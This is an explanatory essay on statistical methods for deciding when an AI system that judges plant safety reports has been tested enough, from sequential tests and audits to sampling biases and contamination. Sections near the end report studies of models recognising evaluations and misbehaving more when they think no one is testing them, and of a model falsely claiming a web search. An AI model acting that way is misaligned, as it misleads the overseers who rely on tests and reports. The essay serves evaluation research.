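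Statisticians call a running measure of evidence with this property an *e-process*. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, note that multiplying ratios in this way is the same as Wald's test without a line for rejection. Multiplying the ratios also lets people resume a test later. If the money runs out when the evidence stands at 12, the plant can report 12 and continue from there next year. By contrast, an engineer who adds reports to a finished fixed plan loses the 5% guarantee.

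### What the extra cases buy

The 59-report plan is also a bet of this kind, but on an error rate of 0%. Each correct answer multiplies the evidence by 1/0.95, so it reaches 20 after 59 correct reports, but a single error reduces it to zero. Betting on 1% instead requires 14 more reports but lets a good system recover from a mistake.

When the supply of cases is limited, being able to stop at any time reduces the chance of approving a good system. With 181 settled reports, the e-process has an 84% chance of approving a system that is wrong on 1% of reports. The fixed plan for 181 reports, which allows four errors, has a 96% chance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains that no test that is valid at every stopping point can have more power at a given sample size than the best test designed for that size. The loss of power can be small, though. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables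 anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes a test that stops early when the full fixed test would very probably succeed. In its example, a 2% larger maximum sample was enough to keep almost all of the power.

If reports keep arriving, the e-process eventually approves every system that is wrong on 1% of them, after 122 reports on average. But it has no rule for refusing a bad system. Wald's full test adds one, and the plant could refuse the system when the evidence falls to 1/20. Two errors in the first seven reports would then lead to refusal, as would three in the first 47. This version wrongly refuses a system with a 1% error rate about 3% of the time.

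| True error rate | Average number of reports in Wald's full test | Reports in the fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 115 | 181 |
| 2.5% | 160 | 181 |
| 5% | 80 | 181 |

Wald's test needs 36% fewer reports on average for the good system and 56% fewer for the bad one. The engineers can get part of the 56% reduction without Wald's test. Under the fixed plan, they can reject a system at its fifth error, because it can no longer pass, and a system with a 5% error rate makes its fifth error after about 100 reports on average.

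*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) proves that in an idealised version of Wald's test, with equal limits on both kinds of mistake, the average saving is always between 36% and 75%. It is 51% when both limits are 5%. If the limits are unequal and very strict, the saving can almost disappear for whichever kind of system takes longer to judge. A plant for which a false licence would be far worse than a false refusal should therefore calculate its own saving instead of expecting half.

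Systems with error rates between the two thresholds take longest to test, and some tests of a system with a 2.5% error rate run far past 181 reports. Online experiments show the same pattern. In simulations for *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), a sequential test used about 19% to 46% fewer observations than a fixed test when there was no effect or a large one. It used slightly more than the fixed test when the effect was half the target size and results were checked rarely. According to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), telling apart two AI models of similar quality may require running almost a whole benchmark.

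A tester can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whether the result is good or bad. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that works this way. In nine settings, it removed 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned trials and changed the scores by only 0.6 percentage points on average. The original plan was to ask about 200 questions ten times each, so there was plenty of repetition to remove. The tool is designed to run longer when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success may reveal a dangerous ability. At the plant the rare event is an error, so the engineers would have to score errors as successes to get the same protection.

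### When the examiner picks the next case

All of these tests assume that the reports are a random sample. An examiner looking for weaknesses would rather follow up suspicions by choosing each case based on the last result. Zhou and colleagues worked out that such an audit can test two opposing claims, but it cannot estimate the overall error rate because the examiner has sought out difficult cases.

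The audit tests two claims. The first is that the system meets a target accuracy on every group of cases above a certain size, such as 5% of the total. The second is that the examiner's way of choosing cases will settle on a group where the system falls short. Each claim has its own e-process, a running measure of the evidence against it, and the audit ends when either e-process reaches 20. Rejecting the first claim reveals a weakness, and rejecting the second means that the system has passed this audit. The chance of a wrong rejection is at most 5%, however the examiner chooses cases and whenever they stop.

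The examiner must set a budget of cases in advance, and the system cannot pass until the examiner has used it up, because the search might still succeed before then. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test of the examiner's claim can do better than chance before that point.

A weakness can show up quickly. Suppose the plant's examiner suspects that the system does worse on reports where two sensors disagree, and tests whether its error rate on them is 20% rather than 5%. Each error multiplies the evidence of a weakness by 4, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.84. Three errors in a row are enough to stop testing. If the system is wrong on 20% of these reports, the examiner needs about 25 of them on average.

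Zhou and colleagues found similar numbers. They simulated a system that answered difficult science questions and gave it a weakness in chemistry. An examiner that knew where the weakness was could expose it with 15 to 25 observations, while examiners that had to learn where to look generally needed more. In a second experiment, the system extracted social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An examiner that learned from each result drew more and more cases from the weak categories.

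Passing is much less informative than failing. Examiners who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often missed the planted weakness and passed systems that had it. Those passes were statistically correct, because they rejected only the claim that this particular examiner would find a weakness. A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the examiner would eventually find any weak group that exists. Better examiners also needed many more cases before they could pass a sound system. The plant should therefore ask who searched, how they searched, and whether the same examiner had found weaknesses planted in other systems.

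### Choosing cases to estimate an error rate

An evaluator can check some cases more often than others and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as each case's chance of being chosen is known. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method for this. A small AI model predicts the larger model's errors on a big pool of questions. The evaluator then checks answers more often where that prediction is most doubtful, and weights each correction to account for how likely the question was to be chosen, as in importance sampling. An e-process turns the results into an interval for the error rate that stays valid after every answer, and testing stops when the interval is five percentage points wide.

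| Task | Pool of questions | Answers checked with an ordinary e-process | Answers checked with CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| General knowledge | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| News topics | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer answers. In a simulation, its 95% intervals missed the true value 2% of the time, within the guaranteed limit of 5%. An earlier method's 95% intervals missed it 16% of the time.

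The savings are relative to another method that allows stopping at any time. An evaluator who can fix the sample size in advance needs about 1,540 randomly chosen questions to get a 95% interval no wider than five points, whatever the system's accuracy. That is fewer than CELEUS used on any of the three tasks. The plant, with a few hundred settled reports, would gain more from a fixed plan or from Wald's test.

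### Staged release

The plant can keep collecting known-answer cases after the test. It could first let the system judge only reports where a mistake would do little harm, and have people recheck every decision. Each recheck adds a known-answer case for that kind of report, which the engineers can use to continue the same e-process.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) studied this practice for self-driving vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* and call it "confidence bootstrapping". A little confidence justifies limited use, and if that use is safe, it justifies further use. They calculate how much longer the system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit, rather than estimating the error rate. The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference and starts from the assessor's probability that the system has no dangerous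 fault. After 1,000 reports without a dangerous mistake, the plant would get these results.

| Initial confidence that the system never makes the dangerous mistake | Further reports it can judge with 95% confidence of no such mistake |
|---|---|
| 50% | 200 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |

Most of the confidence in the lower rows comes from the prior. Bishop and colleagues consider zero faults plausible for a simple safety mechanism but generally not for a complex system based on machine learning. For the complex system, an assessor can instead assume a very low failure rate, which gives nearly the same result over a short period.

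The length of that period depends on how fast use grows. At 1,000 reports a year, 5,000 reports last five years, but at the plant's full volume they last six months. Bishop and colleagues calculate that a fleet growing at a constant rate reaches a limit of five times its past operation in only about 1.45 times the calendar time that past operation took. A plant can therefore keep the risk within its limit by raising the system's share of reports in steps. A single dangerous mistake during early use invalidates the argument, which they consider reasonable because such mistakes should be extremely rare.

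### When should a licence lapse?

A licence based on this calculation should lapse when the justified number of reports runs out, unless new evidence has extended it. It should also lapse after a dangerous mistake. The plant needs a separate alarm for ordinary errors, because later errors do not undo a pass on the approval test. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) demonstrates this with an AI agent's simulated record. The evidence passed the approval threshold on the 14th task, and the researchers then added 340 failures in a row. The certificate was still formally valid, because the guarantee limits only the chance that a bad system ever reaches the threshold.

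The alarm can be a second e-process that tests for deterioration. The engineers test an error rate of 5% against 10%, so each error doubles the evidence and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.947. They withdraw the licence when the evidence reaches 20. But a single test reacts too slowly after a period with few errors. After 500 reports with 2% errors, it would take about 950 reports with 10% errors for the evidence to return to its starting value of 1.

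Zhou and colleagues deal with a similar delay by dividing the stake among many possible starting points. The plant could start a new test each month with a twelfth of the stake and add up the results. A system that stays within the bar then has at most a 5% chance of losing its licence during the year. If the error rate rose to 10% just as a new test began, the alarm would come after about 280 rechecked reports. That takes more than three months if people recheck only one report in ten, so a plant that wants a faster alarm has to recheck a larger share.

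*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) also uses an e-process within a single task, to monitor an AI agent step by step and stop runs that are likely to fail. The method needs at least 59 successful calibration runs to give 95% confidence that it will stop no more than 5% of successful runs. This minimum comes from the same formula as the zero-error rule.

### What does an update do to the evidence?

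The test evidence applies only to the version tested. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that people often assume a customer uses the same model the developer tested because both are called "the model", although the two may differ. A supplier can replace the model behind a product without telling its customers, so the plant should record the version with every decision.

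The plant doesn't have to restart testing after an update. Only disagreements between the two versions can change the error rate, so if they disagree on at most 2% of reports, the new version's error rate is at most two points higher. If the versions agree on all of 149 random reports, the plant can be 95% confident, by the zero-error rule, that they disagree on at most 2%. This check doesn't require knowing the right answers. For the new version to stay within the bar, the old version's upper bound must be 3% or less. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is up to 10%.

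In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) built a sequential test on this principle and tried it on 785 pairs of old and new models. The test approved 56% of harmless updates without any settled answers. Otherwise, it needed them only for cases where the two models disagreed, and it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random checking. The method suits decisions such as stop or keep running, but its guarantee does not cover open-ended text that another AI system grades.

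Even an unchanged model can make different decisions when it is run again on the same questions. When Usama and Qadir reran two models with the questions grouped differently for processing, 0.7% of one model's decisions changed and 0.9% of the other's. At a rate of 0.7%, an unchanged system would have no disagreements across 149 reports only about 35% of the time. The plant should therefore use a longer comparison that allows for a few disagreements.

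They also found that updates affect decisions far outside their stated purpose. Extra medical training changed 9.9% of one model's decisions on non-medical questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points, so an average score would have hidden the change. At the plant, an update meant for reports about pumps could alter decisions about pressure gauges, and new errors in some decisions could offset corrections in others. The FDA lets makers of medical devices specify future changes in advance, and the EU's AI Act exempts some predetermined changes from a new assessment. Both rules depend on evidence that an update changed only what the developer declared. Usama and Qadir's test can provide that evidence for yes-or-no and multiple-choice decisions by comparing the system before and after the update on cases outside the declared area.

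As with repeated tuning, once the engineers have used a set of settled reports to approve or reject an update, they need fresh settled reports or a much stricter threshold for the next update. They should also compare every new version with the one they originally tested, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed.

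## Are cases with known answers like the cases the system will judge?

However the plant decides when to stop testing, it can only test the system on reports whose right answers somebody has established. Suppose 20% of live reports come from a new production line, and nobody has settled any of those yet. The system is wrong on 5% of ordinary reports but on 30% of reports from the new line. Its true error rate over all live reports is

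0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

A test on settled reports would put it at about 5%. With 100 reports that estimate would be rough, and with 100,000 it would be very precise, but on average it would be five points too low either way. If a test leaves out a share q of the target cases, its estimate is too low by

q × (error rate on the missing kind − error rate on the tested kind)

Extra known-answer cases can make up for a missing kind of report only if that kind is a very small share of all reports. The plant could assume that the system gets every report of the missing kind wrong. If those reports make up a share q of the total, the error rate on the other reports must be no higher than (5% − q)/(1 − q) to keep the overall rate within 5%.

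| Share of live reports that the test leaves out | Limit for the other reports | Settled reports needed with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 59 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 73 |
| 2% | 3.1% | 97 |
| 4% | 1.0% | 287 |
| 5% or more | none | no number is enough |

A milder assumption would allow a larger gap, but to justify it the plant would need evidence from the missing kind of report.

### How answers come to be known

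Each way of establishing a right answer favours some reports over others.

| How the plant learns the answer | Reports this favours |
|---|---|
| Investigators study the incident in depth | Serious or expensive incidents |
| Several reviewers agree | Clear-cut reports |
| The plant keeps running and people see what happens | Reports that a reviewer judged harmless |
| Engineers write the report themselves | Dangers the engineers already know about |

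A set of clear-cut reports makes the system look better than it is, and a set of unusually difficult accidents can make it look worse.

### Spectrum bias

*Spectrum bias* arises when researchers evaluate a diagnostic test on patients who do not represent the range of patients it will be used on. This often happens because researchers recruit people with the disease separately from healthy people, and so tend to get "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy" (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). Developers of medical AI still typically use this design for a first validation because it is convenient.

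Two reviews compared studies that had a design flaw with studies of the same test without the flaw. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) covered 184 studies, and a review by Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) covered 487 others. Both used the *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. The table shows how many times higher this ratio was in the flawed studies, with 95% intervals.

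| Design flaw | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases compared with healthy people | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) |
| Different reference standards for different patients | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.1) | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) |
| Only some patients given the reference standard | 1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) |

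The 4.9 comes from only five studies, which is why its interval is so wide. Suppose the plant's system appears to be wrong on 5% of reports that call for a stop and 5% of those that do not. Its apparent diagnostic odds ratio is (95/5)², or 361. If the choice of reports had inflated that ratio threefold, the real error rate on each kind of report would be about 8.4%. With 4.9-fold inflation, it would be about 10.4%.

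The plant cannot correct its own result by dividing it by three, because the size of the bias varies. The two reviews disagree about consecutive enrolment, and Rutjes and colleagues suggest that leaving out complex cases raises measured accuracy while leaving out clear-cut ones lowers it. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases* examined 308 studies of tests for blood clots. In its adjusted analysis, no design flaw had a significant effect and, if anything, studies with weaker patient selection reported somewhat lower accuracy.

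### Verification bias

*Verification bias* arises when the result of the test under study influences which cases get the definitive check. Suppose the system reads 1,000 reports, 50 of which call for a stop. Investigators definitively check every report the system flags, but only a tenth of the others.

| | Calls for a stop | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all settled | 40 | 50 |
| Not flagged, total | 10 | 900 |
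| Not flagged, settled | 1 | 90 |

Among the settled reports, the system catches 40 of 41 necessary stops (98%), but its real rate is 40 of 50 (80%). It seems to clear only 90 of 140 harmless reports (64%), although it really clears 95%. The diagnostic odds ratio is 72 for both the apparent and real rates because the two distortions cancel out. This may be why the last row of the previous table shows almost no effect.

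The engineers can correct the bias by counting ten times each settled report that the system did not flag. The Begg and Greenes formula uses the same idea. Pavlou and colleagues describe its use on a heart scan whose results influenced which patients had the definitive examination. The correction lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised its estimated specificity from 13% to 67%.

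Such a correction can depend on very few cases. The plant's corrected estimate would have been 100% if the investigators had happened to settle none of the ten missed stops, and 67% if they had settled two. The correction also requires them to pick the unflagged reports at random, or by recorded features that the calculation accounts for.

### When a past decision hides the outcome

Sometimes an earlier decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. If reviewers stopped the plant, nobody found out whether it would have run safely. Similarly, courts can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not whether a jailed one would have. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

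Suppose reviewers kept the plant running after 900 of 1,000 past reports and stopped it after the other 100. Outcomes exist only for the 900, and the system is wrong on 18 of them. Its error rate over all 1,000 could be from 1.8%, if it is right on all the other 100, to 11.8%, if it is wrong on all of them. With ten times as many reports and the same proportions, the range would be just as wide.

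If the plant assumed that every past stop was right, it would count every disagreement with the reviewers as an error by the system, including those where the reviewers were too cautious. Under that assumption, if the system would have kept running in 40 of the 100 cases, its error rate would be 5.8%.

Inferring the missing outcomes from similar reports is also risky. A reviewer may have stopped the plant because of something not in the report, such as a noise an operator mentioned on the phone. Two reports can then look identical even though only one concerned a real danger.

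Engineers can sometimes fill in a missing outcome by inspecting the equipment after a stop to see whether it was about to fail. If the plant assigns reports to reviewers at random, it can also use the reports that went to the most lenient reviewer. If that reviewer stops the plant after only 4% of reports, the outcomes of the other 96% are known, so the range of possible error rates is four points wide instead of ten.

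### Do scores on seed questions carry over?

Researchers who study expert judgment have to decide how closely the seed questions must match the real ones. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions because experts do no better on them than other people and the scores do not predict how well experts perform in their own field.

Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, tested what happens when many seed questions come from outside the field. Performance weights beat equal weights on Cooke's combined score but not on calibration, and whether the weights came from relevant or irrelevant questions made no appreciable difference. However, experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different fields, and their results on the questions used to set the weights did not accurately predict their results on new irrelevant questions. Hemming and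 colleagues recommend equal weights when relevant questions are unavailable. A plant deciding whether to approve a single system cannot fall back on equal weights, so without relevant cases it has no basis for approval.

The best evidence would come from studies where the answers to the real questions later became known. Colson and Cooke say such studies are rare because people turn to experts mainly when data are unavailable. One exception they mention is the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting world events that checked some participants' forecasts over several years.

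In their main example, nine experts estimated the damage done by invasive species that ships had brought into the Great Lakes. The 13 seed questions asked about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, and the answers later appeared in official reports. Some of the 41 real questions asked for the same quantities in 2025, which can eventually be checked against records. Others asked what the quantities would have been if ships had never brought the species, which no record can show. The estimated loss of $138 million a year depends on the answers to this second group. Good scores on the seed questions show that an expert knows the lakes as they are, but a further argument is needed to show that the expert can also judge what they would be like without the invasive species.

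### Predictions that developers checked after release

AI developers can check some of their predictions once a model is in use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an older model and has the new model replace the last answer. Graders count how often the new model misbehaves, for example by lying about its use of tools. After release, they count again in the new model's real conversations. The predicted and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5.

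In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the replayed conversations, a representative set of cases, with prompts that OpenAI had picked because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparisons, the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the hand-picked prompts did so in seven, about as often as guessing would. Hard cases are still useful for finding faults, but these were a poor guide to how common the faults would be.

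For GPT-5.4, the method predicted rates no better overall than assuming that each would stay as it was with the previous model, though it did better on most of the rates that changed substantially. It greatly underestimated one rate, predicting that GPT-5.4 would pass off a calculation as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers when the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the software generated answers or how tools behaved, and not from the choice of conversations. The plant should therefore make the test match live use in its working conditions as well as its reports. If the live system can look up sensor readings, it should be able to do so in the test.

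Outsiders can use public conversations instead of a company's own records, though the results are somewhat less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with a public collection and 1.75 with recent OpenAI data.

### Answers the system has already seen

A past case can be easier than a new one because the system has already met its answer. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, which can include published accident investigations. If a system recalls the outcomes of a share L of the test reports, its error rate in the test is

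(1 − L) × true error rate

The next table applies this to a system that is wrong on 10% of new reports.

| Share of test reports it recalls | Error rate in the test | Chance of 59 correct out of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 2% | 30% |
| 90% | 1% | 55% |

The engineers can check whether the system has memorized older reports by comparing its error rates on reports from before and after its training data ends. If it is wrong on 2% of older reports and 10% of newer ones, they need about 140 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The error rate could also be higher on newer reports because the plant installed new equipment in the meantime. The cause hardly matters for the approval decision, because the newer reports are the better guide to future ones either way.

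The simplest remedy is to test only on cases dated after training, but the ones with settled answers are likely to be easier than the rest. If the training data ends six months before the test and a difficult investigation takes a year, the only newer reports with settled answers will be those that investigators could settle quickly. The supply of new cases also runs out, because each new model has later training data, which may include cases that were new to the last one. If the system can search the web, the engineers must also stop it from looking up the outcome during the test.

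### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 AI models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. It measured the chance that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best.

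Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results do not show how often a model notices a test unprompted or acts on it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) examines the effect on behavior by altering models' internal signals associated with tests. The direction of the effect differed between the two models described here. When the researchers made Qwen3 less aware of being tested, the share of harmful tasks it carried out in realistic scenarios rose from 20% to 42%. When they made QwQ more aware, its share rose from 36% to 56%, perhaps because it treated the scenarios as having no real consequences.

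Commercial models show similar signs. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), said it withheld full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests. The company did not trust that the model would behave the same way in a real situation.

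In the plant example, suppose the system is wrong on 10% of the reports it takes to be real but only 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of the test reports, its error rate in the test is 2.8%, and it passes the 59-report test 19% of the time, compared with 0.2% if it recognised none. A longer test would not correct the estimate. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it suspects a test, the tests it recognises can reveal no more than that strategy does, however many there are.

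Realistic cases reduce the problem. GPT-5.2 labelled almost 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. The plant can do a similar check by mixing settled and live reports in the same format and asking the system to sort them. If it succeeds, the two sets differ in some way that the engineers should find, such as tidier wording in the settled reports. If it fails, the result is reassuring only if the system sorted them as well as it could, since a model could detect a difference without reporting it.

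### Judgments that nobody can check

For some kinds of judgment, people can check only the easier cases, and no one will ever establish the truth about the rest. The hope that good performance on the easier cases extends to the harder ones is one form of what AI researchers call *easy-to-hard generalisation*. Much of the research on it asks whether training a model on easy problems helps it with hard ones. Even if it does, the plant still won't know how often the model will be wrong on the hard ones.

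Suppose half of the plant's reports are easy, 30% are of medium difficulty and 20% are too hard for anyone to settle. The system is wrong on 1% of the easy reports and 3% of the medium ones. If the error rate triples again on the hard reports, it will be 9% on those and 3.2% overall, which is within the bar. If it jumps to 40% on the hard reports, it will be 9.4% overall. The results on the easy and medium reports are the same in both cases.

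Hard reports may need the same knowledge and reasoning as easy ones, only more of it, which would support extrapolating from easy to hard. But they may instead be hard because the usual signs are missing. Medicine has an example of this risk. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without. If that figure is a diagnostic odds ratio, scans that are wrong for 5% of women with symptoms would be wrong for about 16% of those without.

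Kaur compares safety tests to *surrogate endpoints* in drug trials, which are substitutes for the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. A substitute counts as evidence only if it predicts the real outcome in the patients concerned. The engineers can test whether easier reports predict performance on harder ones. They set aside the hardest reports that investigators settled, predict the system's error rate on them from the easier ones, and compare the prediction with the actual rate. An accurate prediction makes a similar prediction about somewhat harder reports more believable, but it cannot rule out a sudden jump in errors beyond the hardest settled report.

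The plant can often learn more by spending more on a few hard cases than by extrapolating. If investigators can settle 20 randomly chosen hard reports through unusually thorough inquiry, and the system gets them all right, the upper confidence bound on its error rate for hard reports is 13.9%. Hard reports are a fifth of the total, so they could then add at most about 2.8 percentage points to the overall error rate.

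### Drawing the test from live work

The best remedy for most of these problems is to test the system on a random sample of live reports. People keep making the decisions, the system records its own without acting on them, and experts later determine the correct answer for every report in the sample. Suppose the system is wrong on 1% of ordinary reports and 30% of those from the new line, for an overall error rate of 6.8%. It would pass a test on 59 archived ordinary reports 55% of the time, but a test on 59 random live reports only 1.6% of the time.

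The experts have to settle the difficult reports too. If they give up on three of the 59 and the system is right on the other 56, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is 5.2% with the three left out and 12.6% with them counted as errors. Pavlou and colleagues recommend a similarly cautious approach, called "intention to diagnose", when the diagnostic test itself gives no clear result. In a review of heart scans, this approach gave lower accuracy estimates than the alternatives, such as leaving out the unreadable scans. The plant should therefore keep part of its budget for the slowest investigations.

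A random sample also represents only the period it comes from. One week's reports may miss winter faults or the start-up of new equipment, so it is better to sample from a longer period and to sample again when the work changes.

If live cases are too expensive to settle, the plant can *reweight* its archive. Suppose reports from the new line make up 5 of 100 archived reports but 20% of live ones. Each of the five then counts as four reports, and each of the other 95 as about 0.84. The plant can count the live reports of each kind without knowing their right answers. But the uneven weights reduce the effective number of cases from 100 to about 68, and five reports are too few to estimate the system's error rate on the new line precisely. Even if the system gets all five right, that rate could be as high as 45%. Reweighting also assumes that archived reports from the new line resemble live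 ones, and it cannot help if the archive contains none.

The plant can instead restrict the licence to the kinds of report it has tested and leave the rest to people. In the opening example, if human reviewers are wrong on 8% of reports from the new line, the plant's overall error rate would be 5.6% instead of 10%. As experts settle reports from the new line, the plant can extend the licence in stages.

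This requires a reliable way to identify reports outside the tested range before the system judges them. A label showing the production line may be enough, but unusual or difficult reports are harder to identify. If the filter lets through a tenth of the reports from the new line, the system's error rate on the reports it judges rises from 5% to 5.6%. A system that only just meets the bar on tested reports therefore leaves no room for filter mistakes. The engineers should test the filter and the system together, using a random sample of everything the filter lets through.
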